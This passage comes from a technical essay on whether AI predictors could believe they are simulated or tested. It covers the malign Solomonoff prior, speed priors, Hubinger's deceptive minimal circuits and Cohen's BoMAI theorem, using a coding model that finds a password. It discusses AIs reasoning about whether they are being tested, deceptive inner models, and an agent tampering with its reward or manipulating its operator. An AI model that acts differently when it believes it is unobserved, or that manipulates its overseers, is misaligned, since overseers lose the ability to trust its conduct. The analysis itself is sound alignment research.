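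Kosoy suggests that this might save 100 bits, a factor of about 10^30, which would be enough for the AI to be "practically completely convinced" that it is in a simulation.

We can check how robust this is by adding up some of the other estimates:

| What the simulation has to pay for | Bits |
|---|---|
| Outer universe and output rule (Xu's 16 bytes) | 128 |
| Only one civilisation in a million tries | 20 |
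| Picking this decision from a billion equally important ones in our world | 30 |
| Total | 178 |

The comparison also depends on the length of the ordinary address. Hutter needed 111 bits to get from the universe to one person, which makes the ordinary world's description shorter by 67 bits. Naming a cubic metre and a second took 326 bits, which makes the simulation's description shorter by 148 bits. Neither figure includes the bridge rules. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Kosoy wrote with Alexander Appel, judges that a bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. If the laws take 16,000 bits, as Hutter guessed, even Xu's largest universe, at 8,000 bits, would probably take far fewer bits than the bridge rule.

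Xu would also subtract 20 to 30 bits from the description length of the simulation hypothesis, because the simulators can ignore anyone whose universal machine makes the simulators' universe hard to describe. Xu guesses that this leaves between one in a million and one in a billion of the possible targets. But AI companies don't choose a universal machine when they train a model, so it isn't clear what the simulators would be selecting for.

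The result could be near-certainty either way, depending on a bridge rule that nobody has written down. A difference of 100 bits is enough for near-certainty, but it is only about 12 characters of text, and the estimates differ by far more than that.

The value in the third row of the table could also grow. Charlie Steiner, in a response to Xu's post, accepts that the prior is malign but thinks it's not a big deal. Citing Steiner, a commenter on the post about the Oracle argues that the simulators' advantage shrinks as people run more copies of the predictor. With many copies, the simulators must specify which one they are imitating, and in the limit this takes as long a description as the ordinary address. By this argument, a company that runs its model a billion times has already reduced the simulators' advantage somewhat.

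### Do a trillion simulations outweigh one world?

Wei Dai, who proposed UDASSA, has a version of the argument that needs neither simpler laws nor a convenient place to read the output. Wyeth quotes it at length. Take two universes with the same laws of physics, P, and different starting conditions. One contains our planet. In the other, a civilisation has spread through space and built a trillion full-scale replicas of our planet, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. The shortest programs have these lengths:

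real planet: K(P) + K(our starting conditions, given P) + K(pointer to the planet)

one replica: K(P) + K(their starting conditions, given P) + K(pointer to the replica)

K is Kolmogorov complexity, and the pointer is the address. The program doesn't have to describe the replicas or the nanobots, because they develop from the starting conditions. Dai concludes that each replica has about the same weight as the real planet. A trillion replicas would then outweigh it by a trillion to one, or 40 bits. If only one civilisation in a million builds replicas, the replicas would still outweigh the real planets by 20 bits.

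Whether the number of replicas matters depends on how programs write addresses, as it did for tests and deployments. If programs use raw positions, the weights add up as Dai says. If they use a class and an index, the 40 bits needed for the index cancel the 40 bits that the replicas gained from their number, and the model should be about 50% confident that it is on a replica. Raw positions seem to suit physical planets scattered through space better.

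A bigger problem is that all trillion replicas have to be of *our* planet. A civilisation that copied a trillion different planets once each would give ours a single replica, which is no advantage. If it has more than a trillion candidates to choose from, ours will probably have none. Dai's 40 bits are therefore an upper limit on the advantage from a trillion replicas, and that advantage shrinks by one bit each time the number of planets worth copying doubles.

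### A program that skips the simulators

Suppose that picking out observations because they matter to an important decision does save bits. A program might be able to do this directly, by searching possible worlds for important decisions and printing what the decision-makers see, without simulators having to evolve first. It would save as many bits on the address as the simulators do, and it would involve no simulators with a reason to cheat.

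Cohen tried to estimate which is shorter. The estimates below are his, not Christiano's. He gave each range a 50% chance of containing the estimate he would reach after an hour of thought.

| Requirement | Estimate (bits) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Beings with goals emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program prints nothing before they can control it | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
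| They decide to imitate important observations | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to cheat at some point | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total with simulators | 96 | |
| Direct program | 30 | 18–100 |

The direct program has a 66-bit advantage, or odds of nearly 10^20 to 1. If this is right, simulators who plan to cheat have a negligible share of the weight.

Christiano disagreed with several rows. The fourth and fifth together imply that only one civilisation in a million tries to influence the prior, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. He also argued that the simulators can benefit from the same shortcut. If a short program can search possible worlds for important decisions, a shorter one can probably search for some conspicuous pattern, and a civilisation could produce that pattern as a beacon. Cohen then lowered the third row from 40 bits to 25, which reduces the lead to 51 bits. He thought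 the two search programs would differ in length by only about 8 to 15 bits.

A 51-bit lead is still enormous, but the ranges are wide enough to reverse it. The simulators need only 47 bits at the low end of every range, while the direct program could need 100. Nobody has written either program, and "important decision" is hard to define in English and harder to define in 30 bits.

### When the simulators start to cheat

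The length-only prior's guarantee about predictions seems to contradict the whole argument. A review posted under Xu's article argues that this guarantee means simulators who make false predictions must eventually lose their influence.

Simulators that make false predictions would lose their influence on M, but possibly too late. M's total loss can't exceed the length of the true program. If that length is about 16,300 bits, and M gives the truth a probability of only 2^-100 each time the simulators cheat, the bound allows them to cheat about 160 times, but Kosoy's AI replaces itself after the first. The simulators can also save their false predictions for questions whose answers nobody ever checks, such as what would have happened if the coding model had used the password.

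The same review points out that the guarantee assumes the true source is computable. It therefore doesn't cover a world that contains a perfect Solomonoff predictor, because the predictor isn't computable. This is a serious gap for an agent, since its predictions affect its actions and its actions affect what it sees next.

Wyeth expects an AI's fear of interference to fade. Simulators would step in at pivotal moments, and moments special enough to have short descriptions become rarer as history goes on. An AI that saw many such moments pass without interference would gradually conclude that nobody was going to interfere. But this could take many years, and Dai notes that simulators can abandon old simulations and start new ones from the latest state of the real world.

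### Kosoy's diagnosis: the Cartesian agent

Kosoy traces the problem to the agent's Cartesian design rather than to the length-only prior. Designers of a Cartesian agent treat it as separate from the world it observes. Its hypotheses have to predict its own observations, so each one needs an address and bridge rules. Any capable Cartesian agent that prefers simple explanations and can reason about which civilisations are likely to exist could reach the same conclusion. Kosoy expects this to include agents with speed priors.

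A Cartesian agent can go wrong without any simulators. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel turns black. The AI could hypothesize that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black. This is ridiculous to a physicist, because nothing in physics singles out that camera. But "all pixels are black" is a very short condition for an agent whose hypotheses are about pixels, so adding it makes the hypothesis only slightly longer.

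Wyeth used to think that if the length-only prior gave a simulation high probability, we should too, and that nobody was being tricked. He changed his mind because the prior ignores the fact that any predictor has to run on a physical computer. We know that anything making predictions about our universe must be part of it, so it isn't very surprising that the observations come from a robot rather than the inside of a star. A Solomonoff predictor treats this as an unlikely coincidence that needs explaining. Wyeth compares the resulting argument to the intelligent design argument that, because I was so unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, a thinking being must have made the world for my benefit.

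People and AIs could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree. In the post about the Oracle, the aliens are about to take over a farmer's planet. The farmer protests that nobody would simulate a poor farmer in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. Developers who find the simulation hypothesis silly can't assume that their AI will too.

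Kosoy and Appel's alternative is infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose hypotheses describe the universe without a privileged observer. The agent knows its own source code, looks for where in the universe that code is running, and expects to see the inputs the code receives there. The hypotheses don't need a bridge rule, so simulators can't save bits by offering a shorter one. Kosoy conjectures that two such agents in the same universe would come to agree, but hasn't proved it.

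This would also help with ordinary tests. If only places where the code is running count, the thousands of laptops that just store a benchmark file are excluded, and excluding them no longer requires a rule from outside the theory. The agent would find its code in both test runs and real runs.

Physicalism may not fully remove the problem. A commenter under Xu's post points out that simulators would still gain from concentrating on important decisions. An AI that acts only when the action is acceptable under every hypothesis it finds plausible can tolerate some malign hypotheses, but only if the true hypothesis stays within about 30 bits of the leading one. The commenter doubts that removing bridge rules is enough to ensure this. Kosoy concedes that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism on their own, which would make the original problem less severe.

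### Strangers and developers

Wyeth now accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw. He still guesses that the length-only prior isn't malign in practice, because the simulators would need a simple universe, early evolution, a great deal of computing power and an unusual interest in other universes. Even with all of these, he doesn't think they would have a drastic advantage. The post about the Oracle also concludes that this probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least for now. That seems right for current AI systems, though the bit counts are too uncertain to settle what an ideal reasoner would believe.

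Even if the argument is sound and the coding model assigns a 99.9999% probability to being simulated by strangers in another universe, that is almost no evidence about whether an engineer at the company planted the password.

If the simulators copy our whole world, their copy contains the company, its evaluation team and its customers. The odds that somebody planted the file are then about the same as in the original world. They may even be lower, because the simulators want to influence important decisions, and a fake password in a sandbox gives them little to influence. If they simulate only the model's inputs, there is no company, and nobody planted the file or left it there by accident.

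The simulators' goals also differ from the developers'. A developer's test checks whether the model leaves the password alone. The simulators might reward the model for leaving it alone, for using it or for something unrelated, and the model would have to guess which by working out what kinds of civilisation run simulations. This may or may not make the model more cautious. The model could be almost certain that it is in a simulation and still assign only a 0.1% probability to a test by its developers, the figure that comes from counting its runs.

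## What changes when running time is penalised

The length-only prior doesn't penalise running time, so short descriptions of enormous worlds could do well in the comparisons so far. How much a speed prior changes this depends on how steeply it penalises running time and on which hypotheses the agent is comparing.

### Kt cost and two speed priors

The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined length and time into a single number in 1984:

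Kt-cost(p, x) = |p| + log2 t(p, x)

|p| is again the length of program p, and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x. Each doubling of the running time adds as much to the total as one more bit of length. A 20-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps, or about a trillion, has a total of 60.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turn this cost into a prior:

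S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^-|p| / t(p, x) over every program p that prints x

This is the length-only weight of each program divided by its running time. An older speed prior comes from Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*. Up to a constant factor, it equals:

S_Fast(x) = the sum of 2^-2|p| / t(p, x) over the same programs

S_Fast counts length twice because of the procedure that defines it. A machine starts with a small time allowance and no program. When it runs out of time, it flips a coin. Heads doubles the allowance, and tails ends the run. When it needs another bit of program, it flips a coin to choose the bit and halves the allowance. To run a particular L-bit program for T steps, the machine needs L flips to give the right bits. It also needs about L + log2 T heads to make up for the L halvings and reach T steps. The probability of all these flips is about 2^-L × 2^-(L + log2 T),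 which equals 2^-2L / T.

Suppose one program has 20 bits and takes 2^40 steps, while another has 50 bits and takes 2^5 steps. The length-only prior favours the short program by 30 bits. Under S_Kt the penalties are 60 and 55 bits, so the fast program leads by 5. Under S_Fast they are 80 and 105 bits, so the short program leads by 25. Despite its name, S_Fast penalises running time less than S_Kt does, relative to length, because it takes two doublings of running time to offset one bit of length instead of one.

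### What the theorems say about slow worlds

Filan and colleagues prove that the strings that no program can print within t steps have a combined S_Kt probability of at most 1/t. This is because any program that prints such a string takes more than t steps, so its weight is less than 2^-|p| / t, and the 2^-|p| terms add up to at most 1.

Slow worlds can still be probable under this penalty, because an agent compares hypotheses after it has seen something. By the same proof, programs that need more than 10^120 steps have a combined weight of at most 10^-120, or about 2^-399. But a program that stores a megabyte of text and prints it has a weight of only about 2^-8,000,000. If the agent has just read that megabyte, a slow program that explains it in fewer bits can easily outweigh the one that stores it, without breaking the 1/t limit.

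Another theorem shows that only the fastest programs count in the limit. If some program prints the first n symbols of an endless sequence within f(n) steps, then programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) contribute a share of S_Kt that shrinks to zero as n grows. However, n may have to be extremely large before that share is small. In the proof, the slow programs' contribution relative to the fast ones' is at most 2^|p| × f(n) / g(n), where |p| is the length of the fast program and g(n) is the running time of the slow ones. If the fast program has 1,000 bits and the others are n times slower, this bound doesn't rule out the slow programs dominating until n passes 2^1000, which is about 10^301 observations.

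The theorem also does not cover programs that are slower by only a constant factor, however large. A program that simulates a universe may do nearly all its work before the first observation and then print the remaining observations at a steady rate, in which case it keeps its share of the probability.

### How well a speed prior predicts

The main result of Filan and colleagues concerns prediction. Suppose a computer can estimate the true source's probabilities in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. Let L be the expected loss of a predictor that knows this source. The S_Kt predictor's expected loss over the first n symbols then exceeds L by at most

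2D + 2 × √(L × D)

where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n. For the length-only prior, D never exceeds a constant. If the source is deterministic, S_Kt makes at most a logarithmic number of errors.

The logarithm comes from the time penalty. If a deterministic program of length |p| generates the data in t steps, S_Kt gives the data a probability of at least 2^-|p| / t. Its total logarithmic loss is therefore at most |p| + log2 t bits, and if t is polynomial in n, log2 t grows like log n. If our world were such a program, with a length of 16,000 bits (Hutter's guess) and a running time of 10^120 steps, the penalty would raise the limit on the loss from 16,000 bits to 16,399, about 2.5%. An agent with this prior could learn about our world almost as quickly as one with the length-only prior.

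S_Fast has a weaker guarantee. Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for deterministic sequences, but their method fails for random ones. A program that prints random data has to contain the outcomes, and S_Fast counts those bits twice. For a series of fair coin flips, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to the number of flips, so it guarantees nothing. Filan and colleagues suspect the stronger result is false for S_Fast, but leave the question open.

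*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) finds another difference between S_Fast and the length-only approach. Under S_Fast, someone who has found a compact description of some data should give almost no probability to finding a more compact one much later. The paper calls S_Fast the most conservative of the three priors it compares. A coding model that reasoned this way would have little reason to keep looking for a hidden explanation of the password once a quick one fitted.

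### What the priors cost to compute

Unlike the length-only prior, both speed priors are computable. Filan and colleagues show how to approximate S_Fast in time exponential in the length of x, and S_Kt in doubly exponential time. They also prove that no polynomial-time method can approximate either one closely. As in Putnam's proof, we could use such a method to build a sequence that it always predicts wrongly. A computer could produce this sequence in polynomial time, so the prior should learn to predict it, and so should any close approximation, which is a contradiction.

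Matters improve if the data come from a polynomial-time program. Computing S_Fast then takes polynomial time, and computing S_Kt takes exponential time.

The algorithm behind these results works in phases, and in phase i it runs every program of up to i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps. It therefore finds every program with a Kt value (length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of running time) of at most i. The first k phases take 2^(k+1) × (k − 1) + 2 steps in total, which is about 2.5 × 10^32 steps for a Kt value of 100. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd estimated that all man-made computers up to 2001 had performed at most about 2 × 10^31 operations. A Kt value of 100 would allow a 60-bit program to run for a trillion steps, but such a program is far too small for a universe or even a realistic repository. No AI could use these priors exactly, so for real systems they are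 mainly useful as models of what a preference for speed does.

### Schmidhuber's predictions about our universe

Schmidhuber meant the speed prior as more than a tool for prediction. He took seriously the idea that a machine computes our universe deterministically, and thought it plausible that such a machine would have limited resources. He therefore adopted the 1/t limit as a postulate. If our universe is a sample from the speed prior, Schmidhuber argues, several predictions follow:

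- The universe will not get many times older. The probability that it lasts 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^-n, so a thousandfold increase has a probability of about 0.1%.
- Apparent randomness, such as the timing of radioactive decay, comes from a fast pseudo-random generator that physicists have yet to discover.
- Large quantum computers will not work well, because simulating them would take too many resources.
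- Algorithms that need truly random input from the environment will not scale well.

He conceded that there was no evidence for the hidden generator and suggested that few people had looked for it.

Physics seems to fit the length-only prior better than a speed prior. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger notes that the central formula of particle physics fits on one page, while quantum systems are notoriously hard to simulate. Physicists know many approximations that would give nearly the same results with much less computation, but we see no sign that nature uses them. Hubinger allows that a speed prior may do better with things like brains, because evolution selected them to save energy and longer computations tend to use more of it.

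An AI can have a speed prior whether or not Schmidhuber is right about the universe. If he is wrong, the AI will start with too much confidence in worlds that take little time to compute and will need evidence to correct this.

### A universe against a sandbox

Lloyd estimates that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the big bang. If we count each operation as one step, the running-time penalty under such a prior is log2(10^120), or about 399 bits. A stand-alone sandbox is a much smaller world, consisting only of the coding model's files and a simple simulated computer. If computing it takes 10^25 operations, the penalty is about 83 bits, so running time alone would favour the sandbox by about 316 bits. The exact number of operations hardly matters, since a sandbox that took ten billion times fewer would reduce the penalty by only another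 33 bits.

The sandbox is therefore ahead by 316 bits, which gives it odds of about 10^95 to 1. But 316 bits is only enough to encode about 40 characters of text, and the sandbox program has to contain its files.

Some of that text must appear in both programs. No law of physics predicts the characters of the password, so both programs need the same bits to specify them, and these bits cancel in the comparison. A sandbox program also needs extra text to reproduce patterns that the universe program generates from its laws and history, such as how engineers make mistakes and why their files resemble one another. The sandbox lengths in the table below count only this extra text. The universe program's length consists of 16,000 bits for the laws and 326 bits for the address, without any bridge rules.

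| Program | Length (bits) | Time (bits) | Cost under S_Kt | Cost under S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universe | 16,326 | 399 | 16,725 | 33,051 |
| Small sandbox | 8,000 | 83 | 8,083 | 16,083 |
| Medium sandbox | 16,500 | 83 | 16,583 | 33,083 |
| Large sandbox | 800,000 | 83 | 800,083 | 1,600,083 |

Under every prior, the small sandbox beats the universe and the large sandbox loses to it. Running time changes the result only for the medium sandbox, which beats the universe by 142 bits under S_Kt but loses by 32 bits under S_Fast and by 174 under the length-only prior. In general, S_Kt reverses the length-only result only if the sandbox program is less than 316 bits longer than the universe program. For S_Fast, the limit is 158 bits, or about 20 characters.

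A bare sandbox might be the best explanation for a model that has seen one short file, while a universe would probably be the best explanation for a model whose observations include everything it has ever read. The time penalty will rarely decide between them. It also can't offset the length of a detailed description of the present-day Earth, because skipping cosmic history saves at most 399 bits, or about 50 characters.

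The 399 bits may be far too low. Lloyd's number is a *lower* limit on the work needed to simulate the universe, and it assumes a quantum computer, while the theorems about speed priors use ordinary Turing machines. On ordinary machines, the known general methods for simulating quantum systems exactly take time that grows exponentially with the number of quantum bits, and Lloyd estimates that the universe's matter can hold 10^90 bits. The logarithm of the running time could then be around 10^90, and the prior would favour even the large sandbox by an enormous margin. An agent with S_Kt on an ordinary machine would therefore not believe in exact quantum physics. It would look for an approximation that gives the same observations but takes less time to compute.

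### Tests inside our world

A local test, unlike a bare sandbox, takes place in the same world as deployment. A program that outputs what the model sees in a local test therefore has to compute that world first, just as a program for deployment does.

Suppose the test takes place three months before the deployment. According to Lloyd, the number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age. The universe is more than ten billion years old, so three extra months add less than a billionth of a bit to the penalty. S_Kt therefore gives practically the same odds of a test versus real use as the length-only prior.

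S_Fast can change these odds because it counts the address twice. In the earlier example with a million tests and a billion deployments, the model's credence in a test was 3% if each address consisted of a class and an index, because one test run had 31 times the weight of one deployment run. Doubling the address lengths squares this ratio to nearly 1,000, which almost offsets the greater number of deployments and raises the credence to about 50%. But if all runs share one class, or if addresses are raw positions in space and time, every run has the same weight. Doubling the address lengths then keeps the weights equal, so the credence stays at 0.1%, the share of runs that are tests.

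A speed prior would therefore not make an AI more or less trusting of its surroundings when it comes to ordinary tests. It is much harder to say whether the prior makes a difference to nested simulations.

### Does a time penalty weaken nested simulations?

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that penalising running time might reduce simulators' influence on the prior's predictions. The simulators have to evolve and simulate other universes before their program prints anything useful, so faster programs may dominate.

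Kosoy suggests that the simulators might save 100 bits. Under S_Kt, this advantage disappears if their program takes 10^30 times as long to run as the ordinary one. Under S_Fast, the saving counts twice, so their program would have to take 10^60 times as long.

Our own universe gives some idea of how large the factor could be. By Lloyd's estimates, man-made computers had performed about one in 10^89 of the universe's possible operations by 2001. If the simulators put the same share of their universe's operations into simulating all of ours, the extra penalty would be about 296 bits. That would cancel Kosoy's 100 bits under either prior. A more advanced civilisation would presumably use a much larger share, which would make the penalty smaller.

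However, the simulators may need to compute only the coding model's inputs, not the distant galaxies. If their own universe were small and fast, their whole program might take 10^90 steps, for a penalty of 299 bits. This is 100 bits less than the ordinary program's penalty, so penalising time would double the simulators' advantage. Xu concedes that a universe with very fast inhabitants might still dominate. On an ordinary machine, simulators who faked the results of quantum experiments could have an enormous advantage over a program that computed them exactly, but so could a program that faked the results without any simulators.

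The earlier objection was that a practical prior would favour fast programs and so neglect the simulators' slow universe. This is a good reason to doubt that simulators could influence a practical system by having their universe literally run. It is an equally good reason to doubt that the system would consider a literal simulation of our own universe, since most of our stars are just as irrelevant to the prediction.

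### A fast program that contains a slow search

Hubinger raised a different objection in his 2019 paper *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. He asked whether the fastest program for a task could behave well for a while and then cheat. Planning to cheat takes time, so one might expect the fastest program to leave it out.

Hubinger's answer involves programs that learn. If a program has to handle a huge range of tasks of the form "classify this image, given these examples", the fastest approach may be to search for a model that fits the examples and then run it. The fastest search usually finds a model that is easy to find rather than the fastest one, and Hubinger expects such models to be simple. The outer program would then satisfy a speed prior, while its inner search would follow something closer to a length-only prior, with all of that prior's problems.

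The formal version assumes that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that solves them well has to work by search, and that for at least one of these tasks the search produces a deceptive model. Hubinger then combines the tasks into one large task, whose smallest circuit has the same flaw. As a commenter noted, the proof uses nothing specific to deception and would work for any other property. It shows that a problem somewhere in a set of tasks can become a problem for a single task, but it assumes that the problem exists.

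Another commenter doubted that the fastest program would search at all. If a search always ends with the same answer, a program could save time by storing that answer. For a small number of tasks, it could use a giant lookup table. Hubinger replied that such a table grows with every task added, while a learning method needs about the same time for each. For example, a table seems unlikely to find the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function faster than moving downhill would. The commenter accepted this for an unlimited range of tasks but still expected well-chosen shortcuts to be faster than learning.

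A fast predictor of the coding model's observations might contain a general reasoner. Its opinion about simulations would come from its own preferences among explanations, and the outer prior would favour the reasoner only because it predicted well and quickly. It couldn't run whole universes inside a fast program, so it would have to reach its opinion with less computation.

### Thinking about a universe without running it

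Kosoy thinks an agent could estimate in general terms which civilisations are likely to exist and what they want, without simulating any particular universe. This method, which Kosoy calls metacosmology, would take less computing time than simulation, so Kosoy extends the warning about Cartesian agents to those with speed priors.

S_Kt counts the steps that a program executes, not the steps that the world it describes would take. The disagreement with Xu is therefore about whether the program has to compute the simulators' universe step by step. If it does, it needs an enormous number of steps. If it only has to conclude that such simulators are common and predict what they would show, it might need no more computation than a few hours of careful thought.

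Kosoy's argument seems right, and it means that a speed prior gives little protection against a capable reasoner. But it doesn't show that the simulation hypothesis is more probable, because the ordinary hypothesis allows the same shortcuts. A program can use physics to predict a server's behaviour without computing every particle since the big bang, just as an engineer does. If both hypotheses can be evaluated quickly, their running-time penalties roughly cancel, and the odds again depend on the laws, addresses and bridge rules, which nobody has measured.

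### Hard time limits

A simpler way to deal with slow programs is to exclude them. The agent then considers only programs of up to N bits that finish within T steps, and gives equal weight to every N-bit string it could run as a program. A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* recommends this prior for thinking about real AI because it keeps the length-only prior's guarantee about total loss, though only relative to programs within the limits.

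Another commenter replied that such limits "usually rule out our own universe as a hypothesis". If T is 10^30, the limit allows a sandbox that takes 10^25 steps but excludes a universe that takes 10^120, however short its program is. Under S_Kt, the universe hypothesis could overcome its 399-bit penalty for running time by correctly predicting about 50 characters of text that rival hypotheses could not predict at all. Under a hard limit, its probability is zero and no evidence can raise it.

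Filan and colleagues compare S_Kt, which needs no preset time limit, with an earlier predictor by Vladimir Vovk, whose user has to set one in advance. Vovk's predictor can then fail on any source that needs more time, even if a slightly higher limit would make the source easy to predict.

If the coding model had a hard limit of 10^30 steps, it couldn't believe in a literal, particle-by-particle version of real use, a local test or a nested simulation inside a universe as large as ours. A much smaller universe with simulators might fit, but the simulators would have to evolve and do all their work within the limit.

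An approximate model of our world could fit easily. The first commenter pointed out that most of science outside particle physics is about finding good approximations. A program could represent the company, its evaluators and its customers in broad terms, and treat "somebody planted this password" as one possible detail. That detail would add almost nothing to the running time, so an agent with this kind of model would again rely on ordinary base rates.

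Another program within the limit might be a predictor with its own prior. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that stopping a universal predictor after a fixed number of steps gives a computable prior, which a program can implement by including the time limit and a little extra code. An agent limited to 10^30 steps could therefore have among its hypotheses a predictor that stops after 10^25. If that predictor tried programs in order of Kt, it would reach only a Kt of about 75, which is too low for any interesting world. A cleverer predictor could do much better, and might consider simulators as Kosoy describes. The second commenter worried about this case in particular, since such a predictor might have its own goals.

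The bare sandbox, a world with no company and no production database, would also qualify, and it leads to the strangest beliefs. If the model uses the password there, the program only has to produce some text in reply.

Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives an example of how a preference for speed can produce such a belief. In it, a learner models the physics of balls bouncing in a box from data in which each ball hits only its near neighbours. The simplest program checks every pair of balls for collisions, but a faster one checks only neighbours and predicts the data perfectly until the balls begin to mix. Similarly, if nothing the coding model did in earlier runs had an effect outside the repository, a fast program could leave out the outside world. It might predict that using the password will produce an error message, because an error message takes little computation to predict.

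A model with this belief wouldn't think it was being tested or in real use, because the world it believed in would contain no evaluators or customers. More varied experience would help. If some of the model's earlier actions had changed things outside the repository and it had later observed the consequences, a program without an outside world would have predicted those observations badly.

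## A theorem about penalising memory

A program that leaves out the outside world uses less memory as well as less time. Michael Cohen, who estimated the length of the simulators' programs, helped turn this observation into a theorem. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an imaginary agent called Boxed Myopic AI, or BoMAI. Under certain assumptions, a steep enough penalty on memory eventually makes BoMAI plan as if nothing it caused outside its room could affect its reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives a fuller version of the theorem with a slightly different prior.

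### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In each episode, BoMAI tries to maximise only that episode's reward. If the operator presses a button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps.

BoMAI therefore can't gain anything by influencing the outside world. Nothing leaves the room until the door opens, and by then the operator has given all the rewards for that episode.

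However, BoMAI also has to believe this. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable world-model given everything it has seen, and plans as if that model were true. (In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, though less and less often as BoMAI learns.) Two world-models could fit its experience equally well. In one, the reward is the number that the operator types. In the other, it is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell of the computer, perhaps long after the operator has left. The two models agree as long as nobody tampers with the cell, but an agent that believed the second might trick the operator into arranging for someone to tamper with it later. As with the planted and forgotten passwords, the data can't distinguish the two models, so which one BoMAI believes depends on the prior.

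### What a memory cell costs

Each of BoMAI's world-models is a Turing machine that reads actions and prints observations and rewards. During an episode, it can work only on a short tape with ℓ cells. Between episodes it can also use an unlimited tape, but it can't print anything.

This arrangement gives the second model a larger penalty. To print a reward that depends on what happens after the operator leaves, the machine has to compute those events during the episode, on the short tape. The first model can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends and then update it on the unlimited tape, which carries no penalty.

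In the 2019 version, the prior weight of a world-model is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The weight also depends on which machine it is, in a way that the proof leaves open. If β is 1/2, each cell costs one bit of prior, and if β is 2^-100, each cell costs 100 bits. The 2021 version fills in the rest:

weight ∝ β^Space / (S² × N_S), with Space = ℓ + log2 S

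S is the number of internal states in a machine, and N_S is the number of machines with S states. Doubling S adds about as much storage as one extra cell, so log2 S counts as memory.

### Benign world-models

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if its rewards have the same probabilities as some real quantity F, whatever the agent does. F must not depend on any outside event that the agent's actions in the same episode helped to cause. The number that the operator types meets this condition, but the number in the memory cell a year later doesn't.

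The theorem relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, the assumption that, for small enough ε, every ε-accurate world-model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. A world-model is ε-accurate if, while the agent follows its own policy, the model's probabilities for the entire future differ from the true ones by at most ε.

The Eventual Benignity theorem then states that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof goes as follows:

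1. The true world-model is among the candidates, which is another assumption. An earlier theorem by Hutter then ensures that BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes ε-accurate and stays that way.
2. By the Space Requirements Assumption, any such model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.
3. Combine all the models that need more memory than the true one into a single rival. The chance that the evidence favours this rival by a factor of c or more infinitely often is at most 1/c, much as a gambler at fair odds has at most a 1/c chance of multiplying a stake by c.
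4. Choose β small enough that the true model starts more than c times ahead of the rival. The chance that BoMAI keeps returning to models that need more memory is then below 1/c.
5. Otherwise, BoMAI eventually uses only accurate models that need no more memory than the true one. By step 2, these are benign.

### How steep the penalty has to be

The assumption doesn't specify how much more memory the other models need, so the proof has to work even if the difference is a single cell. Suppose that, before any memory penalty, the prior gives the true machine a weight of 2^-16,000, in line with Hutter's guess about known physics. The larger machines might have a combined weight close to 1. For the 2019 prior to favour the true machine over them by 1,000 to 1, it has to penalise each cell by about 16,010 bits. If every harmful model needed at least a million extra cells, a penalty of about 0.016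 bits per cell would be enough.

BoMAI's penalty grows in proportion to the number of memory cells a program uses, and the designers can raise the penalty per cell until it outweighs any given advantage from being shorter. The speed priors have no such setting, and S_Kt adds only 20 bits to the penalty for a program that takes a million times as long. The steepness of the penalty matters more here than whether it applies to memory or time. Cohen's first draft of the theorem penalised computing steps within an episode at a similarly steep rate.

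Even a steep memory penalty doesn't stop BoMAI from eventually learning the truth, because each model's penalty is fixed while evidence against a wrong model accumulates from one episode to the next. But this could take a very long time. If an accurate model of the room and the operator needs a gigabyte of memory, a penalty of 16,010 bits per cell comes to about 1.3 × 10^14 bits. At 10,000 bits of evidence per episode, BoMAI would need about 13 billion episodes to overcome that penalty.

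### Acting as if every episode were a closed test

Suppose the coding model worked like BoMAI, with an operator who grades each repair before leaving the room. The password may open a production database outside the room, but under a benign world-model nothing that happens to the database can change the grade. The coding model would therefore decide whether to use the password based only on how it expected the operator to grade this. An agent that believed it was always in a closed test, where only the score matters, would do the same.

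But the coding model needn't believe that it is being tested. Its world-model can include the company, the customers and the database, and can update them all between episodes. A benign world-model can include either a planted password or a forgotten one, and the theorem doesn't make either more probable. If a world-model with a planted password has a probability of 40% and one with a forgotten password has 60%, BoMAI plans as if the password were certainly forgotten, because it uses only the most probable world-model. The probability it assigns to being tested would then affect its behaviour only by changing which world-model is most probable.

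The theorem also depends on the room being sealed. If the coding model has a network connection and could break into the server that stores its grade before the episode ends, the true world-model isn't benign. The Space Requirements Assumption is then false, because it would imply that the true model needs more memory than itself. Most coding agents today have some access to outside systems, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, whatever their priors.

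"Benign" also doesn't mean harmless. Wei Dai objected to the word because BoMAI still has a reason to manipulate the operator into giving the maximum reward. It might persuade the operator of a worldview in which AIs deserve generous rewards, which the operator might then spread outside the room. Cohen replied that BoMAI wouldn't choose its words for their effects outside the room, so any catastrophe would be an accident. The published papers use "unambitious" in their titles instead.

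### Testing the assumption on simple games

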